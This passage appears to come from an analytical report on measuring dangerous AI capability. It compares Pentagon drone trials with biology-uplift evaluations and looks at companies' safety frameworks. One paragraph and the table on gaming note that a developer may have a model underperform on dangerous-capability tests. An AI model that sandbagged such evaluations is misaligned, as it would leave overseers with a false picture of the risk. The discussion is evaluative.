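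### The Pentagon's drone trials

Military drones have the opposite problem, since many physical tests exist but few isolate what the AI contributes. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program holds trials called Gauntlets to decide which one-way attack drones to buy. These are cheap drones that destroy themselves when they strike.

At the first Gauntlet, in February and March 2026, 26 companies brought drones to an army base in Georgia. Soldiers trained for two hours on each system, then flew it against fixed targets up to 6.6 miles away in open country and 1.2 miles away in a congested urban setting. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that the 0-to-100 score combined performance on the two missions with the soldiers' opinions and the company's estimated production capacity. *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, from the same publication, reports that evaluators also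 timed how long the soldiers took to set up the drone and find the target.

This composite index is sensible for a buyer, but it is a poor measure of what a drone can do, because a company could raise its score by building a bigger factory. Officials wrote that the leaderboard was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). They added that a capable drone that was hard to operate could score worse than a less capable one that was easy to use.

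The winning drone, from the British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner Skyfall, scored 99.3, almost 12 points ahead of the runner-up. Its main advantage was its connection to a human pilot through a fibre-optic cable, which enemy jamming can't affect and which gives the pilot a clear picture until impact.

The second Gauntlet, in late summer, was harder. Its organisers planned for jamming, moving targets and unscripted missions, and gave soldiers four days of training. They published separate leaderboards for long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting, which together form a small capability profile. Neros, an American company, came first at close quarters and third at long range with the same drone.

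*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that soldiers flew 1,858 sorties in the program's second trial. All 11 long-range drones reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first trial had reached 10 km. Some of that improvement probably came from a rule change, because each company entered a single drone for both missions in the first trial but could enter one designed for distance in the second.

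### How much of the flying is autonomous?

People flew the missions in both trials. For the second, organisers treated manual piloting as the minimum and expected autonomy to be an advantage, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. The optional features they had in mind included recognising targets automatically, searching an area without satellite navigation and letting one person control several drones. Scores were based on mission outcomes and soldiers' ratings, so autonomy counted only as far as it helped a soldier complete the mission.

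*Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros's winning drone, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target an operator has selected. This is useful when jamming cuts the radio link in the last part of the flight, but a person still searches for the target and chooses it.

The Pentagon plans to field more than 200,000 "lethal, artificial intelligence-enabled drones" by 2027. That label could cover both a drone that steadies its aim for the last few hundred metres and one that searches for targets by itself.

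Some systems go further than the Archer. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and struck its own target in September 2026, although it relied on a map that people had drawn. A test of the drone alone would therefore understate what it and its operators can do together, just as a test of a language model alone can misjudge what a novice can do with it.

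### Do racing results foreshadow weapons?

Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, compare the 2025 Abu Dhabi race to the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo over human Go champions in 2016 and 2017, and argue that the US military has largely overlooked the race.

The Delft drone raced without outside positioning aids, and a weapon needs much the same ability when an enemy jams its signals. People have also moved from drone racing into weapons, as the competitive racers who founded Neros did.

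The argument against using drone racing to measure dangerous capability is that it tests only one of the steps in an attack. A drone on a known course does not have to find a target, tell it apart from similar objects or cope with someone trying to stop it. Anduril's aircraft twice failed to find the fire in the XPRIZE Wildfire trials, and TII's drone lost to Minchan Kim partly because it could not recover from a collision.

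Faster flight adds little danger if autonomous drones still can't find their targets, because a weapon is limited by its weakest step. If an operator can pick the target, though, finding it no longer limits the drone, and better flying immediately makes it more dangerous. Racing results are therefore more relevant to drones like the Archer than to fully autonomous weapons.

Cheap drones make the reliability of each one less important. If each has a 10% chance of getting through, and they fail for unrelated reasons, at least one of 20 will get through about 88% of the time. But if all 20 depend on the same radio link, one jammer may stop them all. A leaderboard that lists each drone's average success doesn't distinguish between those cases.

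### How the three kinds of measure perform

A measure of danger needs to have a clear unit, cover the abilities that matter, give early warning and be hard to game. The table checks both cases against these criteria.

| | Composite index | Task suite | Expert elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Index points, with no fixed relation to harm | Tasks or steps completed | Probability of a stated event |
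| Coverage in biology | Knowledge, mixed with unrelated skills | Any step that testers can safely set up | Every step, including untested ones |
| Coverage of drones | None in indices of language models | Flying, aiming, ease of use | Drones the experts know about |
| Early warning | Fast but unspecific | Good if testers record partial progress | Uneven |
| Gaming | Developers can train a model to underperform | The same, and entrants can tailor systems to the test | Experts may have a stake |

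A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise because a model's mathematics improved while its knowledge of virology stayed the same, or the reverse. A rise is best used here as a reason to run specific tests sooner, because the index, like training compute and pretraining loss, doesn't identify the danger.

Task suites do better in both cases if the tasks include the hard step. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. These are closer to laboratory work than an exam is, but they involve no hands-on work. The 50% success rate usually used to define a time horizon is also an arbitrary cut-off for danger. A 10% chance of success may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly but far too low for someone who has one attempt.

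Drone companies and AI companies have opposite incentives to game these tests. A drone company wants a high score because a better ranking brings larger orders. Neros, for example, won an order for 14,000 drones at the second Gauntlet. An AI company testing its own model for dangerous knowledge has a reason to prefer a low score, since a high one could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Auditors should therefore look for exaggeration in drone trials and weak effort in biology tests.

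Expert elicitation has the widest coverage, but its record in biology is poor. Before Hong and colleagues announced their results, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual rate. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate at 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate at 16%.

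Biosecurity experts had also expected high scores on the written virology test to come later than they did. They underestimated what models knew and overestimated what novices could do with that knowledge, so moving all their forecasts earlier or later would correct one error and worsen the other.

Experts are more useful for linking a test result to real harm, which no test does by itself. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only roughly doubled despite the fivefold difference in laboratory success, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles. But nobody can check the 0.7% directly, and the same forecasters had just misjudged the trial.

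### Separate thresholds for each risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not add dangers together. Each company has a safety framework that sets separate thresholds for different risks and requires stronger protections when a model crosses one. The 2025 versions covered these areas:

| Company | Framework | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research |
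| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |

"Manipulation" here means changing people's beliefs and behaviour, not handling objects.

A model that crosses a biology threshold needs extra safeguards even if it is weak at hacking. These thresholds are based on what people could do with the model's help, not on its exam scores. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, is roughly the point at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

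It is hard to establish whether a model can help a novice cause severe harm, so companies have sometimes acted before they were sure. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definite evidence that it could give a novice this kind of help. Written tests suit this cautious approach well. A low score, if it reflects the model's full ability, means the model probably can't help a novice much, while a high score is a reason for caution even if the laboratory evidence is unclear.

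Words such as "meaningfully" in the thresholds leave room for judgement, and the company that wants to release the model makes that judgement. Separate thresholds can also miss abilities that are dangerous in combination but individually fall below each threshold.

None of the three 2025 frameworks has a threshold for robots or drones, though the companies revise these documents and could add one. OpenAI's framework lists "long-range autonomy" as a research area, but this refers to AI working independently for long periods, not long-distance flight. Google DeepMind separately tests whether its robot models avoid unsafe actions, which addresses accidents more than deliberate misuse.

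Some biology tests are moving towards physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. If real laboratory robots could do the same work reliably, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less. The biology threshold would then depend partly on progress in robotics.

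Drones are harder to fit into such frameworks because their developers are often not the companies that wrote the frameworks. The Delft team, for example, works at a university, so a company's framework for its own general-purpose models would not apply to the team's drone.
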